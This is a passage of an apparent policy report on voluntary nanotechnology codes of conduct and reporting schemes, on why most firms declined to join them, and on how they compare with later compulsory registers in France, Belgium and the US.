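While Defra and the EPA were asking firms for data, companies, a fund manager, an environmental group and the European Commission were writing codes of conduct for firms and laboratories. None of these codes obliged anyone to send information to a regulator, so signing up took little effort, but outsiders could not easily tell whether signatories had kept their promises.

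### The Responsible Nano Code

Britain's main code grew out of concerns the Royal Society had raised. In 2006 the society formed a partnership with the Nanotechnology Industries Association and Insight Investment, a London fund manager that saw possible problems for investors. The Nanotechnology Knowledge Transfer Network, a publicly funded body that connected researchers with companies, joined later. *The Responsible NanoCode* (Collinson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2010) explained that the partners wanted to make clear how companies should behave while the law was incomplete. They did not want to replace or prevent legislation, and they hoped legislators might later build on the principles.

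The working group that wrote the code had members from eight companies, including BASF, Unilever, Tesco and the nanomaterials firm Oxonica. Others came from universities, the trade union Amicus, the consumer group Which? and the charity Practical Action. On 13 May 2008 the group agreed on seven principles, which appear in full in Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology accountability* (2008). An organisation that adopts the code undertakes to:

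- make its board, or a senior executive or committee chosen for the task, accountable for its work with nanotechnologies;
- identify the people with a stake in that work, engage with them and respond to their views;
- maintain high standards of health and safety for its workers, and consider workers at other stages of the product's life;
- assess the risks to the public and the environment thoroughly, and minimise them;
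- consider the wider social and ethical effects and help to address them;
- encourage its business partners to adopt the code;
- be open about its use of nanotechnologies and report regularly on how it carries out the code.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Responsible Nano Code* (2007) responds to an earlier draft of the code. The academy welcomed the idea of a code of ethics for the industry but expected laws to remain necessary because some organisations would always act irresponsibly. One of its fellows summed up the principles as "Motherhood and apple pie". Few people would object to them, so a company might conclude that it already met them all.

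The academy's main warning was that companies might lack a motive to follow the code properly. Doing so could be expensive, since a company that really responded to its stakeholders might have to change its research programme. As the code had no penalties, its power would depend on "there being a disadvantage in failure to comply". Someone therefore had to be able to judge whether a company was complying, which was difficult because the draft required companies to engage with their stakeholders without saying clearly who these were. The academy asked whether a company that failed to involve all of them would have broken the code.

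The final text met some of the academy's objections. It covers the whole life of a product, including distribution and disposal, which the academy said the draft had ignored. It also adds a principle on transparency. But the working group did not adopt the academy's proposal to make boards responsible for auditing.

The organisers did have a plan that could have put companies at a disadvantage for ignoring the code. A subgroup led by Rachel Crossley of Insight Investment was to turn the code's examples of good practice into detailed criteria by the end of September 2008. In 2009 an independent group was to assess organisations against these criteria, possibly including some that had not adopted the code. A company could not then have avoided a poor result by refusing to sign, and investors could have compared it with its competitors.

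This benchmarking does not seem to have taken place. Cranfield University won the contract to develop the code further but could not obtain any funding, according to *The Responsible Nano Code*, an account by SocietyInside. SocietyInside is the organisation of Hilary Sutcliffe, who started and ran the initiative. Three of the four founding partners had paid for the code to be written, and a charitable foundation, a group of companies and several European research projects paid for later work. The initiative never received money for a larger effort, despite what SocietyInside calls "significant interest" from business, research funders and foundations. By 2010 Collinson and colleagues, including Sutcliffe and Crossley, were saying that the code was never meant to be an auditable standard. It set no levels of performance and gave no guidance on definitions or measurement.

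Nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that adopted the code. The eight companies in the working group helped to write it, but that does not show that they reported on how they followed it.

### The European Commission's code for research

On 7 February 2008 the European Commission adopted a code for nanotechnology research. The code covered work from basic science to the development of new technology, but not the manufacture or sale of products. The Commission issued it as a recommendation, a European Union (EU) act with no legal force, and asked member states to encourage funding bodies, employers and researchers to adopt it voluntarily.

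The European Commission's *Commission recommendation on A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies* (2009) sets out the code's seven principles, which are meaning (research should be comprehensible to the public and serve its interests), sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. In the foreword, Jean-Michel Baer, a director at the Commission, wrote that the code was very likely "the most advanced existing model" for governing nanotechnologies. Governments were to consider using the principles as criteria for research funding, report to the Commission every year and help it review the recommendation every two years. The Commission also wanted to monitor how widely organisations had adopted and applied the code, but left the criteria to be agreed later with the member states.

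An EU-funded project called NanoCode, with partners in eight European countries, Argentina and South Africa, later looked into what had happened. Its first review, *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices* (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010), found that the countries most active in nanotechnology often followed similar principles but had generally not adopted or recommended the code itself, and seldom mentioned it.

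The project then surveyed people who planned, managed, funded or regulated nanotechnology research. It received 304 replies between August and October 2010, including 140 from researchers and 35 from business. It also gathered the views of about 150 people in interviews and focus groups. Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda (2011) reported the results in *Stakeholder’s Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies*.

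| Survey question | Number who answered | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the code before this survey? | 298 | 52% |
| Is it an appropriate way to put its principles into practice? | 237 | 75% |
| Do you know of any government measures to encourage it? | 246 | 20% |
| Has your organisation adopted it? | 118 | 21% |
| Do your organisation's policy guidelines or mission statement mention it? | 175 | 8% |

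Even the awareness figure is probably too high for ordinary researchers, because in most countries the project invited selected experts. In France it invited about 1,000 people, many of them working scientists. Only about 30% of the 116 who replied had heard of the code, compared with 84% in the other countries with a lot of nanotechnology research. Some of those who had heard of the code said they had never read it.

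The adoption rate is even less reliable. It represents 25 adopting organisations, and more than half of the respondents skipped the question. If none of their organisations had adopted the code, the rate among all 304 respondents would be 8%. Respondents may also have been guessing. When asked about their own governments, 41% of those who answered believed that their government had adopted the code, although only the Netherlands had.

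More than 80% of respondents supported each of the six principles other than accountability, so low adoption did not reflect hostility to the principles in general. Under the code, researchers should remain accountable for the effects of their work on "present and future generations", and in French and German the word came close to meaning legal liability. One respondent asked whether Einstein should answer for Hiroshima. Research organisations and officials in Germany would not discuss adoption further until the Commission changed this principle. In addition, 61% of the 146 organisations that answered said they already applied other codes or guidelines.

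Most respondents (58%) thought that voluntary codes needed "teeth", meaning enforcement and monitoring, as did 22 of the 33 business respondents. The business result is surprising if companies prefer codes because nobody enforces them, but the group was small and included insurers, retailers and trade associations as well as manufacturers. Suggested penalties ranged from public criticism to the loss of research funding and a legal duty to comply. Grobe and colleagues pointed out that the stronger measures would contradict the code's voluntary character.

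The Netherlands came closest to enforcing the code, with a plan in 2010 to make compliance a condition of funding for nanotechnology projects. The NanoCode project produced a tool called the CodeMeter to help organisations carry out the code, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, a page in the Commission's research database. The project's partners intended it for self-assessment, so it did not provide an outside check.

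### The Nano Risk Framework

The most detailed procedure came from an unlikely pair: EDF, the environmental group that would later criticise the EPA's programme, and the chemical company DuPont. They began working together in September 2005 and released the Nano Risk Framework on 21 June 2007. Environmental Defense (2007), as EDF then called itself, described six steps for a firm that develops or uses a nanomaterial:

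1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile the material's life cycle, from the sourcing of ingredients through manufacture and use to recycling or disposal. The firm gathers information on the material's properties, its hazards and the likely exposure, starting with a recommended minimum called a "base set".
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the options for managing them, such as enclosing a dusty process or changing the product.
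5. Decide what to do, and document the decision.
6. Review new information regularly and change course where necessary.

The second step would often have revealed that nobody had tested the material. In that case, the firm was to assume a reasonable worst case or draw on what was known about a similar material, and then choose precautions to match. For instance, a firm that did not know whether a powder harmed the lungs would treat it as harmful and keep workers from breathing it. The firm could relax its precautions later if tests showed that the powder was safe. Bowman and Gilligan noted in *The Private Dimension in the Regulation of Nanotechnologies* (2010) that the framework also supported keeping workers' exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

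The framework was a sensible way to handle an immature risk science because it called for stricter precautions when data were missing, which gave firms a reason to run the tests. By contrast, a firm could leave the toxicity section of the British or American government forms blank without consequence. The framework's weakness was that the firm itself decided which worst case was reasonable and whether its precautions were sufficient.

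DuPont tried the framework on three materials. The first was a titanium dioxide product that protects plastics from sunlight. Many of its particles were larger than 100 nanometres, so it was only partly a nanomaterial. DuPont compiled a full hazard and exposure profile before putting it on sale. The second was carbon nanotubes in plastics, which were still at the research stage. DuPont tightened its internal procedures for them and listed questions to answer before any product reached the market. The third was a form of iron that might clean polluted groundwater. Applying the framework raised questions about physical safety and where the particles would go, and DuPont decided not to pursue the material until it could answer them.

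The iron case is the clearest example of a firm holding back after following one of these voluntary procedures. The evidence is modest because DuPont chose the three materials and the people who wrote the framework reported the results. DuPont was also only evaluating the iron, so it did not have to withdraw a product.

A year after the launch, the Environmental Defense Fund (2008) listed the framework's users and supporters. DuPont had made it mandatory for all its nanotechnology work, and Nanostellar, a start-up, had announced it was using the framework for its catalysts. General Electric had endorsed and recommended it, which is a weaker commitment than using it. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had encouraged insurers to look for evidence that the projects they covered had followed the framework. Firms would have had a financial reason to comply if insurers had charged more for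 projects without such evidence, but the announcement gave no example of this. The Environmental Defense Fund reported more than 3,000 downloads from nearly 100 countries but didn't give the total number of firms using the framework.

A coalition of civil society groups and trade unions attacked the draft framework in a 2007 open letter, calling it "at best, a public relations campaign" and warning that it could set a precedent for leaving public policy to industry. DuPont's chief sustainability officer, Linda Fisher, said the company did not see the framework as a substitute for regulation and hoped it would help governments write rules.

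In 2011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards used around the world, published a technical report based on the framework. All 21 members of the American advisory group on nanotechnology had supported basing the report on it, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's blog. A technical report is only guidance, so even a company that follows ISO standards does not have to apply it.

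### BASF and the Swiss retailers

BASF, the world's largest chemical company, published its own nanotechnology code in 2004. The company promised to sell products only if it could guarantee their safety "on the basis of all available scientific information and technology". But if hardly anyone has studied a material, the available information may contain no warning. BASF also promised not to put economic considerations ahead of safety, health and environmental protection. Bowman and Gilligan found no explicit account of how the company would put the code into practice at its headquarters or in its subsidiaries.

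An association of Swiss retailers followed with a code in February 2008. Its members, who included the supermarket chains Migros and Coop, promised to get information from suppliers about products made with nanotechnology and to inform customers openly. Large retailers had some power over suppliers because they could refuse to stock a product if the supplier did not answer. The NanoCode survey provides slight evidence that the code was used, since respondents listed a retailers' code among the rules their organisations applied. There is no good evidence that either the BASF code or the Swiss one changed what companies sold or how they handled it.

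### How the codes compare

| Code | What could be checked | Who checked | Formal cost of a breach | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASF's code (2004) | Broad public promises | BASF | None | One company |
| Nano Risk Framework (2007) | The firm's written record of its decisions | The firm | None | Never counted; DuPont and Nanostellar were known users |
| Responsible Nano Code (2008) | Adopters' own reports | Nobody independent, since the benchmarking lacked funding | None | Never counted |
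| European Commission's code (2008) | Criteria left for later | Governments were to report each year | None, unless a funder imposed one | One national government; 25 organisations in the survey |
| Swiss retailers' code (2008) | Whether retailers had questioned their suppliers | The retailers | None known | Members of one association |

Bowman and Gilligan compared three of these codes, leaving out the European and Swiss ones, with a safety programme at Luna Innovations, a small American company. None of the four began with mandatory reporting or an independent audit. Bowman and Gilligan attributed much of this to the fact that experts could not yet give safe exposure levels for many nanoparticles. The codes therefore contained aspirations instead of measurable limits, which left no clear violations to punish.

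That explanation is only partly convincing. An auditor would have needed a reliable exposure limit to judge whether a factory's air was safe, but anyone could have checked whether a company had put a named executive in charge, written a risk assessment or published a progress report. The Responsible Nano Code required all three in some form. Its benchmarking failed for lack of money, before the science could become an obstacle.

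Bowman and Gilligan also thought that fear of public criticism might make companies keep their commitments, especially well-known companies. BASF and Tesco had reputations to protect, but a small firm that sold nanotube powder to other manufacturers had much less to fear, because few members of the public would have heard of it.

The European code seems to be the only one of the five whose adoption anyone has surveyed across many organisations, and that survey relied on what respondents said about their employers. Participation rates can be calculated for the British and American government schemes, but not for the Responsible Nano Code or the Nano Risk Framework. Even a count of adopters would not have shown whether they behaved differently from other companies. The 2009 benchmarking could have provided some evidence of this if it had gone ahead and included companies that had not signed.

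## Why did most firms stay out?

Joining a government scheme meant handing documents to a regulator, while signing a code of conduct required almost nothing of a company. The EPA still expected 25–50% of the American firms that made or used nanomaterials to take part, or 150 to 300 of an estimated 600 or so, according to *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. By December 2008, 27 companies had reported, which was 4.5% of 600.

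The same briefing described the basic difficulty soon after the programme opened. Nanotechnology firms as a group would gain if many took part, because a good response would give the EPA a reason to hold off on compulsory rules. But each firm that joined had to take on the work and the legal risk itself.

Neither government seems to have published a survey of non-participants' reasons for staying out. The evidence comes from officials' explanations, lawyers' advice and two studies based on companies' own accounts of how they dealt with risk.

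### Little hazard data to send

American officials believed that most companies had never produced toxicity data. *Risk Assessment of Engineered Nanomaterials* (Helland, Scheringer and colleagues, 2007), a survey of companies in Germany and Switzerland, supports this view. Between December 2005 and February 2006, the researchers contacted 135 companies that had nanomaterial products on the market. Forty replied, 20 from each country, and 25 of the 40 had fewer than 100 employees. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers asked only about the nanomaterial product each company made in the largest quantity.

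Of the 40 companies, 26 did no risk assessment of their nanomaterials, and 13 did one sometimes or always. Ten had tested their material for toxicity, 18 had not, and the other 12 did not know or did not answer. The most common tests were for acute effects, which appear soon after exposure. There were nine of these, compared with five for genetic damage and four for cancer. Only four companies had looked into whether people or other organisms might take up the particles.

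Many companies could not describe their material fully. Sixteen did not give complete information on particle size, and 17 had not considered surface charge, which affects whether particles clump. Even so, 20 to 27 companies, depending on the question, were sure that no particles could escape during production, use or disposal.

Helland and colleagues also found no pattern in which companies assessed risk. Those whose particles might escape or persist were no more likely to do so than the rest. The survey took place before either government scheme opened, and only 30% of the companies replied. If companies that took safety seriously were more willing to answer, the share of all companies with data was lower than the survey found.

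A lack of toxicity data better explains why submissions were thin than why other firms sent nothing. Both governments accepted incomplete forms, so a company with no toxicity studies could still have reported what it made and how its workers handled it. But a regulator would have learned from the empty toxicity section that the company was selling an untested material, so a cautious manager might have preferred not to report.

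### Unclear scope and staff time

The EPA wrote in its launch notice that it had not tried to set "definitive boundaries" for the materials that firms could report. It referred firms to examples in an earlier paper and offered a contact for questions. Leaving the scope open let companies report unusual materials, but it also made it easy for them to decide that their products did not count.

Some companies did see themselves as outside nanotechnology. For *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries* (Groves, Frater et al., 2009), a study commissioned by Defra, researchers at Cardiff University asked 50 companies for interviews about corporate social responsibility. Fifteen agreed, 13 declined and 15 never replied. Four answered that they were not technically involved in nanotechnology, although the researchers had identified them as companies that were.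 A cosmetics company that gave an interview said that its pigments and emulsions were not strictly nanoparticles. Four companies out of 50 is a small share, but some of the 15 that never replied may have taken the same view.

Reporting also took time. The EPA estimated that a response to the Basic Program would take 154.3 hours on average, or almost four weeks of full-time work for one person. It estimated 2,500 hours for the In-Depth Program, which is well over a year of full-time work. Several commenters had warned that the full form would be a burden for small and medium-sized businesses that did not know the chemicals law. Such businesses also had trouble planning ahead. One company told Groves and colleagues that for a small firm "a long timeframe is six months".

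A participant could spend much less time than the EPA estimated. Strem, the catalogue supplier, reported about 64 materials. At the EPA's estimate of 154 hours each, that would have taken nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work, but its 106-page file shows no sign of that much work. A company could join with little effort by sending a short description, but a careful one had more to do, because WilmerHale advised clients to review their safety practices and check their compliance with the chemicals law before they sent anything.

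### Trade secrets

Regulators wanted to know a nanomaterial's size, coating and method of production, which may be what distinguishes it from a competitor's. Many of the 13 companies that refused the Cardiff interviews cited business confidentiality, along with time and cost. Two of the 15 that agreed said voluntary reporting schemes would run into difficulty over intellectual property. One of them, a nanomaterial manufacturer, said small changes in production could greatly alter what a material did, so "you have to hold the IP close".

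A company that did research for food manufacturers told Groves and colleagues that if its customers discussed their work on nanotechnology, competitors would learn from it. It said that if they kept quiet, the public would assume they were using nanotechnology anyway, and that if they denied using it, nobody would believe them.

Most of the interviewed companies did not raise confidentiality, although the most secretive ones had probably refused to be interviewed. Both governments offered to keep submissions confidential, but Defra still received very few. An American participant could keep even its name secret, but it then had to prepare a second version of its submission with the confidential parts removed. Officials in other federal agencies could see the original if they had clearance. Fear of losing secrets probably kept some companies away, but the British result suggests that a promise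 of secrecy was not enough to persuade them to take part.

### Small rewards and a legal risk

Participants got little in return. The EPA promised to acknowledge them on its website unless they had claimed their identity as confidential. They might also receive comments from EPA staff on how they handled their materials.

WilmerHale could imagine larger rewards. Customers might come to expect their suppliers to participate, as many already expected certification under ISO 9000, a standard for quality management. Participation might also reassure insurers and worried neighbours. But customers were unlikely to demand participation while hardly any suppliers took part. More generally, Coglianese and Nash, in *Motivating without Mandates*, describe the incentives in voluntary environmental programmes as "often modest".

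Joining could also get an American company into legal trouble. If it had failed to file a required notice for carbon nanotubes or another chemical that the law treated as new, its voluntary report might reveal the breach. Two commenters had asked the EPA to let such companies file the missing notice without a penalty, and several others wanted participants to be exempt from future reporting rules. The agency replied that it would not exempt anyone from the chemicals law for taking part.

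The law firm WilmerHale warned that the EPA could impose substantial fines, stop production and seize products, even from a company's customers. It knew of no such action over a nanomaterial, but EPA enforcement lawyers had attended the last public meeting on the programme, and in December 2007 the agency had reportedly told a congressional subcommittee that companies were failing to file notices. A submission might also reveal that a company had gone beyond the legal exemption for research, held back a worrying health study or broken rules on waste or workplace safety.

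The programme's results show that companies had some reason to worry. Of the 106 materials received by 1 September 2008, the EPA identified 18 as potentially "new" chemicals, and several companies turned out to owe it a notice. Some of the 18 were not breaches because they were still at the research stage, and the agency stressed that it had made no formal legal finding. Technology Law Source wrote that this disclaimer should relieve several companies, but that the EPA might still take enforcement action.

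The law was also unclear when companies had to decide. The EPA did not publish an explicit statement that carbon nanotubes differed legally from graphite until 31 October 2008, three months after the target date for voluntary reports.

Companies that suspected a breach had the most reason to stay out, so possible new chemicals may have been even more common among the materials that nobody reported. Without joining the voluntary programme, these companies could still use the EPA's general policy of waiving penalties for violations that a company found in its own audit, disclosed promptly and corrected. The fear of revealing a breach depended on how the EPA interpreted American law, so it does little to explain the equally poor response in Britain.

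### No law in sight

Companies might have accepted these drawbacks if staying out had looked worse. WilmerHale saw "a very real risk" that low participation would lead to a compulsory and more burdensome rule. A congressman had announced hearings on gaps in the law. The city of Berkeley, California, had acted on its own, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, was considering it.

The companies in the Cardiff study were less worried. Almost all thought stricter regulation could be very destructive, but they tended to be confident that the rules would not change much in ways that hurt their business. Groves and colleagues found that few saw uncertainty about future rules as a strong reason to regulate themselves. The sample was small, with only fifteen companies willing to take part. Their confidence was reasonable, though, because no compulsory scheme had replaced Defra's by the time the study came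 out, nine months after that scheme closed.

### How unsettled science added to the other causes

American law requires a company to tell the EPA promptly if it learns that one of its chemicals may present a substantial risk. A company that runs no tests has no results to report. It may still want to run reliable tests, because a clean result will reassure customers and regulators. If the tests are unreliable, a clean result proves much less, but a bad one can still create legal trouble.

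Some invented numbers show how lopsided this can be. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 nanomaterials are dangerous, and that a test detects 60% of the dangerous ones but also flags 20% of the 900 safe ones. Testing all 1,000 would raise 240 alarms, 180 of them false. Of the 760 materials that pass, 40 would be dangerous. A company that orders this test therefore has a 24% chance of an alarming result that it may have to report. A pass only lowers the chance that its material is dangerous from 10% to about 5%.

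Of the 13 companies that assessed risk in the survey by Helland and colleagues, five said they could not reach a conclusive result. In the Cardiff interviews, some smaller companies complained that outside laboratories were slow and that their tests did not suit nanomaterials. One manufacturer said it could make ten materials in a single production run by changing the settings, and it wanted a test that would show which were less toxic. Another saw no point in paying for full toxicity tests until it could make its product consistently.

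Free riding was also hard to detect because there was no agreed measure of how much safety information a nanomaterial company owed. Officials can compare a factory's emissions with a target, but these schemes had no equivalent. A participant that sent one data sheet received the same acknowledgement as one that sent a full dossier. EDF's *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) pointed out that governments could not judge how complete or selective the voluntary data were. A company that sent nothing could say that its product was outside the scope, and customers and competitors had no good way to check.

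The codes of conduct had a similar problem. Several appeared at about the same time, and Groves and colleagues reported a worry that companies would wait to see which one became the standard. If enough companies waited, no code would become the standard.

### A joining decision with invented numbers

Consider a small American company that sells one nanomaterial. All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the EPA's estimate of the hours. If the company joins the voluntary scheme, it expects the following costs and benefits:

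- $10,000 in staff time, for 154 hours at about $65 an hour;
- $5,000 for the risk to its trade secrets, from a 2% chance of losing $250,000;
- $10,000 for the legal risk, from a 10% chance that the report exposes a breach costing $100,000;
- a gain of $3,000 from publicity and the EPA's comments.

Joining therefore costs $22,000 overall. Suppose that a compulsory reporting law would cost each company $40,000, and that 300 companies face the same choice. The chance of a law is 70% if none of them joins and 10% if they all do. If they all join, each company's expected cost from the law falls by 60% of $40,000, or $24,000. That is $2,000 more than the cost of joining, so the industry is better off if everyone joins.

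If each participant lowers the chance of a law by the same amount, however, a single company that joins reduces it by only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $80 to that company. Joining costs $22,000, so each of the 300 companies stays out and hopes that the others join.

A regulatory backstop can change the result only if early reporting saves a company something later. The table compares joining with waiting, ignoring the $80. In some rows, a company that reported voluntarily is exempt from the new law, while in the others it pays for both voluntary reporting and compliance.

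| Chance of a law | Does the voluntary report count? | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $26,000 | $4,000 | Wait |
| 80% | No | $54,000 | $32,000 | Wait |
| 10% | Yes | $22,000 | $4,000 | Wait |
| 80% | Yes | $22,000 | $32,000 | Join |
| 40% | Yes, with an amnesty for past breaches | $12,000 | $16,000 | Join |

If the voluntary report does not count under a later law, joining costs $22,000 more than waiting, however likely the law is. If it does count, joining is cheaper once the chance of a law exceeds 55% ($22,000 divided by $40,000). An amnesty removes the $10,000 legal risk and lowers that threshold to 30%.

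The American programme was close to the case in the first row. The EPA had said only that it would consider using its legal powers, and it had refused to offer an amnesty or an exemption from later rules. It promised to reduce duplicate paperwork for participants that also had to file notices for new chemicals, but this promise did not cover a future reporting law.

The example leaves out some practical factors. Waiting postpones the cost, which makes it more attractive than it appears in the table. A very large company might join anyway, because it has more to lose from a law and its participation is more likely to influence the government. A trade association can divide the work among its members, which may partly explain why the carbon black and silica associations sent such long submissions.

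### What earlier American programmes achieved

The EPA's 33/50 programme of 1991, often treated as the model for a successful voluntary scheme, was no better than the nanomaterials programme at persuading companies to join. The agency invited about 8,100 companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, and about 1,300 (16%) joined, most of them large corporations. The nanomaterials programme attracted at most 18% of the companies that the EPA approached individually.

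The advantage of 33/50 was that the EPA could track emissions from both participants and non-participants, because federal law already required factories to report their releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 56% between 1988 and 1995, beating the target of 50%.

It is less clear how much of this the programme caused. The baseline year was 1988, three years before the programme began, so companies received credit for cuts they had already made. The EPA also counted reductions by companies that never joined. Some companies may have cut their use of a chemical mainly to fall below the reporting threshold. Even so, the agency knew that pollution had fallen, whereas for nanomaterials it had no comparable measure of whether anything had become safer.

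Performance Track, which the EPA started in 2000, offered much better rewards. Factories and other sites with good environmental records could apply using a 22-page form, in which they promised further improvements and a formal system for managing their environmental effects. In return, members received public recognition, fewer routine inspections and relief from some reporting and permit rules.

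Performance Track's results were disappointing. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) found that only 2 of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments to improve. This is a strict test, since missing one commitment was enough to fail it. But the report also found that the programme had no clear plans linking its activities to its goals, and no measures to show whether it was achieving them. Members had also not received some of the promised benefits. In 2006, a Harvard University study funded by the EPA had found that members did not necessarily perform better than non-members.

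Even a valuable reward may not attract many companies if it is hard to obtain. Under Project XL, which began in 1995, the EPA offered to relax particular rules for companies that promised better environmental results, but only about 40 agreements resulted. Intel gained a single emissions limit for a chip factory in Arizona, which spared it dozens of regulatory reviews and saved it an estimated several million dollars. But an agreement took 26 months to negotiate on average and cost more than $350,000, and critics doubted that the EPA had the legal power to waive the rules.

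### Hansen and Tickner's conditions

Hansen and Tickner, who published their criticism of Defra's scheme in 2007, drew their conclusions from a sample of the more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States. According to Nanowerk, the successful programmes offered incentives such as lower costs, publicity and technical help. They also had signed commitments, a baseline, good-quality information and the threat of a law behind them, and they were open about their design and results.

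Hansen said that the threat worked especially well when combined with impartial advice, progress reports and good publicity. The EPA's nanomaterials programme, which opened two months later, only partly met these conditions. It offered small businesses some help and published a baseline after a year, but it did not ask firms to sign a commitment to provide particular data or set a firm quality standard, and its threat was only mild.

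Hansen and Tickner proposed their three-year limit on voluntary schemes partly to motivate companies to join, as they explained in *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures* (2007). Companies would use the time to develop ways of producing safety data, while regulators learned from their experience and drafted the law. After that, companies would have to report before they could get permission to sell a nanomaterial.

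In the example above, a fixed date would raise the chance of a law to almost 100%. This would give the company a reason to prepare, but no reason to join the scheme and report early unless its voluntary report counted towards the new duty.

### The case for starting voluntarily

Supporters of the voluntary approach argued that regulators did not yet know enough to write a good law. Hansen and Tickner cited some commentators who thought compulsory reporting would impose costs on government and industry before anyone knew which data a risk assessment would need. The EPA wanted to learn quickly what was on the market, and later said the programme had taught it how to structure reporting on nanomaterials. A voluntary scheme can test a regulator's questions even if too few companies answer them to give a picture of the industry.

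Shortly before the American programme opened, the lawyer Lynn Bergeson urged companies to take part early and in large numbers (*Good Governance*, 2007). She thought that the EPA had good reason to begin with a voluntary approach, and that early, wide participation would help keep the public's trust, give the agency the data it needed, and show that more burdensome rules were unnecessary.

Her argument was sound for the industry as a whole, but it asked each company to bear the burden of reporting for a benefit that all of them would share. It might have persuaded a large manufacturer or a trade association, but a small company could fully agree and still leave the reporting to others.

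By 2010 there were enough voluntary nanotechnology initiatives to compare with one another and with earlier environmental programmes. Fiorino (2010), in *Voluntary Initiatives, Regulation, and Nanotechnology Oversight*, classified the initiatives by type and examined what made them more likely to succeed. He concluded that they could play a constructive part in overseeing nanotechnology. Hansen and Tickner might have agreed, since they objected to relying on such programmes alone. Their timetable would have made reporting compulsory by September 2009 in Britain and by January 2011 in the United States.

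## Did compulsory reporting do better?

Neither government met that timetable. Britain never set up a national register of nanomaterials, and American companies had no general duty to report theirs until August 2017. California made the first compulsory demand for information in 2009, and France opened the first national register in 2013.

### California and Canada

A 2006 state law let Californian agencies demand information about a chemical from the companies that made or imported it. In January 2009, while the EPA's voluntary programme was still open, the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control used this law to demand information about carbon nanotubes from about two dozen companies and universities, giving them a year to reply. It asked who bought the nanotubes, how to detect them in the environment, what was known about their safety, how workers were protected and whether the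 waste was hazardous. The demand was binding, but it covered one material in one state and reached only the organisations the department already knew about.

At about the same time, Canada's environment department announced plans for a broader survey, a compulsory one-off for companies that had made or imported more than a kilogram of any nanomaterial in 2008. The survey never went out in that form. In July 2015 the government ordered companies to report on a list of 206 nanomaterials if they had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of one in 2014. The replies showed that roughly 50 of the 206 were in commercial use. The higher threshold exempted small suppliers, but it also left out many of the specialised materials that the original plan would have covered.

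### The French and Belgian registers

Since January 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to declare it annually on a website called R-Nano. The rule covers intentionally produced materials in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres. It applies to loose powders, mixtures from which the particles can escape and products designed to release them. Declarants must report the material's chemistry, size, surface, quantity and uses, and name their professional customers. Those who do not comply can be fined.

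By 30 June 2013, more than 930 declarants in France had filed 3,409 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes of nanomaterials, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. About 670 of the declarants were French, so in six months the compulsory scheme had drawn more than 20 times as many domestic organisations as the American voluntary programme had in almost a year.

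The French ecology ministry's latest annual report on the register, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), lists 9,799 declarations in the 2025 round, 9,051 from 1,092 French organisations and the rest from foreign suppliers. The French organisations had made or imported 339,905 tonnes of nanomaterials in 2024. Participation was higher in 2015, when 1,518 French organisations took part and declarations totalled 14,583, but it has been fairly stable since 2023. The fall since 2015 could mean that fewer companies handle nanomaterials or that more ignore the law, and it is hard to tell which without an independent count of who ought to declare.

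The number of declarations also overstates the number of materials. If a manufacturer sells silica to a wholesaler, who sells it to a dealer, who sells it to a paint maker, all three sellers must declare it. In 2018, distributors filed more than 90% of the declarations, according to *A European nano-registry as a reliable database for quantitative risk assessment* (Pavlicek, Part and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of national registers. The five substances that France produced in the largest quantities were calcium carbonate, silica, carbon black, titanium dioxide and magnesium silicate. Most of the tonnage is therefore industrial powders that companies were making long before the term "nanotechnology" was in use.

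Belgium's register opened in 2016 with the same 100-gram threshold as France's. Companies must register a new nanomaterial before they sell it, while in France they declare it afterwards. In 2016 about 100 registrants made 475 registrations for about 150 substances, and participation rose slightly over the next two years. About half of the registrations were for less than a tonne, so the EU's REACH law, which requires registration from one tonne, would not have required them. But the register exempted pigments in mixtures and products already covered by laws for particular sectors.

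Denmark, Norway and Sweden set up narrower schemes. The European Parliament had asked for an EU-wide reporting system, but the European Commission decided against a compulsory register because of the burden on companies, especially small ones. In 2017 it opened an online observatory instead, which gathers information that other databases already hold. Pavlicek and colleagues found that the observatory listed 328 substances but no quantities.

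### Why the American rule took ten years

Throughout its voluntary programme, the EPA could have demanded existing information, but it did not send a draft rule to the White House budget office for review until late 2010. The draft would have required companies to report on their nanomaterials and to notify the EPA before putting one to a significant new use. The notification requirement would have treated many nanoscale versions of existing chemicals almost as if they were new, and industry groups objected that small size alone was not evidence of danger.

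The review lasted for years, largely out of public view. When the EPA published a proposal in April 2015, only the reporting duty remained. Trade associations then argued that the definition of a reportable material was unclear and that the 135-day notice requirement would delay new products. The EPA issued the final rule in January 2017, to take effect in May. Industry groups asked for more time because the agency had not yet published its guidance, and the EPA postponed the date to 14 August 2017. Companies then had a year to report the materials they already handled, so the first full set of reports was not due until more than ten years after the voluntary programme opened.

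The rule applies to companies that make, import or process nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the market, apart from some small businesses. The EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a web page updated in August 2025, describes a one-time report on the material's identity, quantity, production, uses, exposure and any available safety data. The page does not give the number of reports the agency has received.

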